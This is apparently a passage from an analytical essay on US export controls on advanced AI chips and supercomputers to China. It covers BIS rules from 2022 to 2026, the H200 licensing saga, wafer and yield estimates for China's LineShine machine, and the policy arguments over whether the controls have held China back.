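The October 2022 rule also depends on the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence for chips above set performance limits, and for computers containing them, whoever in China ordered them. Officials were to refuse applications by default. The bureau argued that China's merging of civilian and military research had weakened the existing controls by making it harder to tell which goods served restricted uses. It had cited only nuclear weapons in 2015, but now also named military decision-making, autonomous weapons and AI surveillance.

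The rule also applies to factories outside the United States. A factory in Taiwan that uses American software or equipment needs an American licence to make such a chip for a Chinese customer. Without one, a Chinese company can't have its own advanced AI chip design made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips. For 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including NUDT, Sugon, Phytium and the centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen, the bureau extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods. It explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from other countries, so ordinary export controls would not cover them.

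The 2022 rule also covered China's own chip factories. It restricted advanced chipmaking equipment and any American item that the exporter knew would go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. American citizens and companies needed a licence to support such production, even if they shipped nothing.

Another part of the rule covers supercomputers, which it defines as systems with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s reach that speed, so many AI clusters count as supercomputers. The restriction covers their design, operation, maintenance and repair. Even a chip that an exporter could normally ship to China as a replacement part needs a licence if it is for a supercomputer. The bureau expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the controls on advanced chips, but only five from the rule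 on supercomputers and chip factories.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the performance limits and restricted more chipmaking equipment. It added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory's capacity and bandwidth.

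| | 2015 listing | Rules since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | four named institutions | all of China, with stricter rules for listed organisations |
| Finished chips | any American item, case by case | advanced chips, with denial presumed until 2026 for nearly all of them |
| Chips from foreign factories | no special rule | licence needed if the factory uses certain American technology |
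| Chipmaking equipment | no rule | licence needed for advanced equipment |
| HBM | no rule | licence needed since December 2024 |
| Computing rented abroad | no rule | licence needed above a threshold since November 2026 |

### The rules in December 2026

American policy on finished AI chips has changed direction several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how, in April 2025, the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to meet the earlier limits. The government allowed sales again in July, then announced it would take 15 percent of the revenue.

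Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its score is about 989 teraflops × 16 bits, or 15,800. Officials still presume denial for chips above either limit.

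An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders. It can ship to China and Macau at most half as many units as it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The exporter must also certify that no rule on end users or end uses forbids the sale, which excludes the listed supercomputing centres.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad. The US government closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as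 one. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies in those countries. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the rule gives them fewer ways to rebut this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around the export limits through third countries.

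China's government also limits the supply. The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

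Unlike NUDT in 2015, a Chinese company may now have an American licence and still be unable to import its chips.

### How many chips each side needs

TaihuLight has 40,960 processors, OceanLight 107,520 and LineShine 45,360. The three machines, built over ten years, have about 194,000 processors in total, fewer than the number of accelerators in one American cluster, Colossus 1.

The H200 trade gives a sense of what Chinese AI companies want. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, though most had to stay outside the mainland. Each allowance was nearly as large as the number of processors in OceanLight. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have a combined FP16 peak of about 590 exaflops, equal to 54 LineShines. Even 10,000 H200s, the number several companies each received, have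 nine tenths of LineShine's FP16 peak.

### The wafers behind LineShine

Each LX2 has two compute dies, so LineShine needed 90,720 working dies, not counting spares. Its builders have not disclosed the die size, manufacturing process or yield (the share of dies that work), so any wafer count depends on assumptions. A plausible middle case is a 600-square-millimetre die with a 50 percent yield.

Factories make dies on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. Some dies at the edge are incomplete, so a common estimate of the whole dies on a wafer is

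dies = π × 150² ÷ *A* − π × 300 ÷ √(2*A*)

where *A* is the area of a die in square millimetres. For a 600-square-millimetre die this gives 90, of which 45 would work. LineShine would then have needed about 2,000 wafers.

| Assumed die size (mm²) | Assumed yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers for LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 70% | 100 | 900 |
| 600 | 50% | 45 | 2,000 |
| 800 | 20% | 13 | 7,100 |

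A production line that starts 10,000 wafers a month would need six days in the middle case and about three weeks in the worst case.

The yield is the least certain assumption. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and in the simplest model the yield falls exponentially with area. SMIC's newest known process, called N+3, makes Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone chip that SemiAnalysis measures at about 140 square millimetres. If 80 percent of these chips worked, 38 percent of 600-square-millimetre dies made with the same process would work. If 60 percent of the phone chips worked, 11 percent of the larger dies would.

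Morgan suspects the LX2 has spare cores, which can raise the yield a lot. Nobody has shown that the LX2 uses the N+3 process, and a more mature process would probably have fewer defects.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that SMIC's N+3 process is not viable for large AI chips. SMIC prints the circuits with deep ultraviolet light, an older method than the extreme ultraviolet light that TSMC uses. TechInsights expects low yields on large dies because of the limits of this method and because the process is new. It also thinks China may keep developing the process for national pride, even if it is not a commercial success.

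Each accelerator in CNIS, the Chinese GPU-style machine, has an FP16 peak of 470 teraflops, so matching the combined FP16 peak of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would take about 1.26 million of these accelerators. If each contained as much silicon as an LX2, making them would take 28 times as many wafers as LineShine, or about 56,000 in the middle case. If each contained half as much silicon, it would take 14 times as many wafers as LineShine.

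Memory would be a bigger problem. At 64 gigabytes each, the accelerators would need 81 petabytes of HBM, 56 times as much as LineShine has. LineShine uses 363,000 stacks of 4 gigabytes each, and the accelerators would need 20 million of them. Larger stacks would reduce the number but are harder to make, and Chinese companies cannot freely import them.

China's actual yearly output of AI chips is harder to estimate, partly because manufacturers keep their yields secret. It can't be negligible, since the Sugon 8000 cluster alone is reported to have 100,000 Chinese accelerators. James judged in August that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market. But domestic chips can dominate a market with few imports and still fall well short of demand, and the Express Tribune reports that Chinese companies need more and more computing power for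 AI.

### One state customer and many companies

For a government that wants one machine, low yields mainly raise the cost. At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, LineShine's compute dies would have cost $40 million in the middle case and $142 million in the worst case. TaihuLight cost about $280 million in total. Morgan argues that a country that wants to design aircraft and nuclear weapons cannot wait for an embargo to end, and that China can easily afford such machines.

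Low yields also reduce the number of chips available to the AI industry. If factories can process only a limited number of wafers, a fall in yield from 50 to 20 percent cuts chip output by 60 percent, and the industry cannot quickly make up the loss by spending more. Supercomputers draw on the same wafer supply, but they need so few wafers that a government can give them priority.

Falling behind also matters more in AI training than in simulation. LineShine took about three years from the start of hardware work to its TOP500 debut. If the largest AI training runs grow 2.5-fold a year, as Matsuoka assumes, they grow about 16-fold in that time. A simulation centre can still do useful work on an older machine, and TaihuLight remained on the TOP500 nine years after its debut. But an AI company that trains on a fixed stock of chips falls further behind its competitors every year.

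Software takes more work on unusual hardware, and a state can pay a few expert teams to do it. The team behind the satellite-image network made training on a LineShine node ten times as fast, but it had only that network to speed up. In an AI company, many engineers constantly try new models and can't rewrite the basic routines for each one, so they need libraries that are already fast. A chip maker can write these libraries, but the work is only worthwhile if many customers use the chip.

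AI companies also sell their results, so cost matters more to them than to a ministry that wants a climate forecast. A company whose chips use four times as much electricity per calculation has higher costs than its rivals, but electricity is a small part of the price of an AI cluster, and Beijing's import limits protect domestic chip makers from Nvidia. The Chinese government could also pay for AI training, as it did for supercomputers, but it would have to spend more each year to keep up, and the money would not remove the limits on wafers and HBM.

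### Policy arguments about the precedent

Opponents of export controls argue that they drive China to build its own industry and cost American companies their market. The best-known opponent is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. He had a large financial interest and was talking about AI chips, but the supercomputers are good evidence for his side.

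NUDT replaced Intel's accelerator with its own. The 2022 rule was meant partly to hold back Chinese supercomputers, yet LineShine's hardware work began after it took effect. The machine runs at 27 times the speed at which the rule applies, and it is at one of the 28 organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security singled out. The bureau wrote in 2024 that China was responding to the restrictions by paying for research, extra factories and domestic makers of chipmaking equipment.

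But the bureau also wrote that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades. TaihuLight's processor, whose design predates the 2015 decision, supports this. The H200 episode also weakens Huang's argument, because easing the controls did not restore the market. When Washington allowed sales, Beijing held the chips back. Huang's supporters could reply that years of controls had convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. The H200 trade can't settle this, because both governments would probably have wanted some independence anyway.

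Supporters of the controls point to the drawbacks of going without foreign technology. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute on conflict and cooperation, told Reuters in June 2026 that China "is hoping to convince the world export controls are useless" and is counting on people to ignore the details. Reuters notes that LineShine contains no advanced AI chips, probably because the United States still restricts the tools to make them.

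The strongest evidence that the export controls set China back is Tianhe-2A, which arrived about two years late with a fifth of the denied chip's memory bandwidth. LineShine also needs about four times as much power as H100s to reach the same FP16 speed, but that figure overstates the effect of the controls. Part of the gap exists because LineShine's builders wanted a machine for simulation and gave it fewer low-precision units.

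Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's N+3 process falls between the 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations, and that SMIC developed it with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. This is weak evidence that the equipment controls have failed, since they may take full effect only when SMIC needs more or better machines. Domestic toolmakers could also learn to supply those machines before then.

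Other experts consider the supercomputers poor evidence of either strength or weakness in AI. Those who spoke to Reuters in June did not think LineShine was the world's fastest computer for AI work. Goodrich said it "would not crack the top five" if the large cloud companies submitted their systems to the TOP500. Reuters also cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, which found that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Addison Snell, head of the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, was surprised that China wanted recognition for having the top machine, but not that it had it.

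This is a good argument against using the TOP500 to rank countries in AI, but a weaker reason to ignore LineShine. Its builders had to obtain more than 90,000 large dies and 363,000 HBM stacks, package them, and keep the whole machine running for hours, and AI clusters need the same skills. If the HBM is Chinese, LineShine is also early evidence that China can make a component the United States restricted in December 2024. If the HBM came from foreign stock, LineShine provides little evidence about whether China can supply its AI industry.
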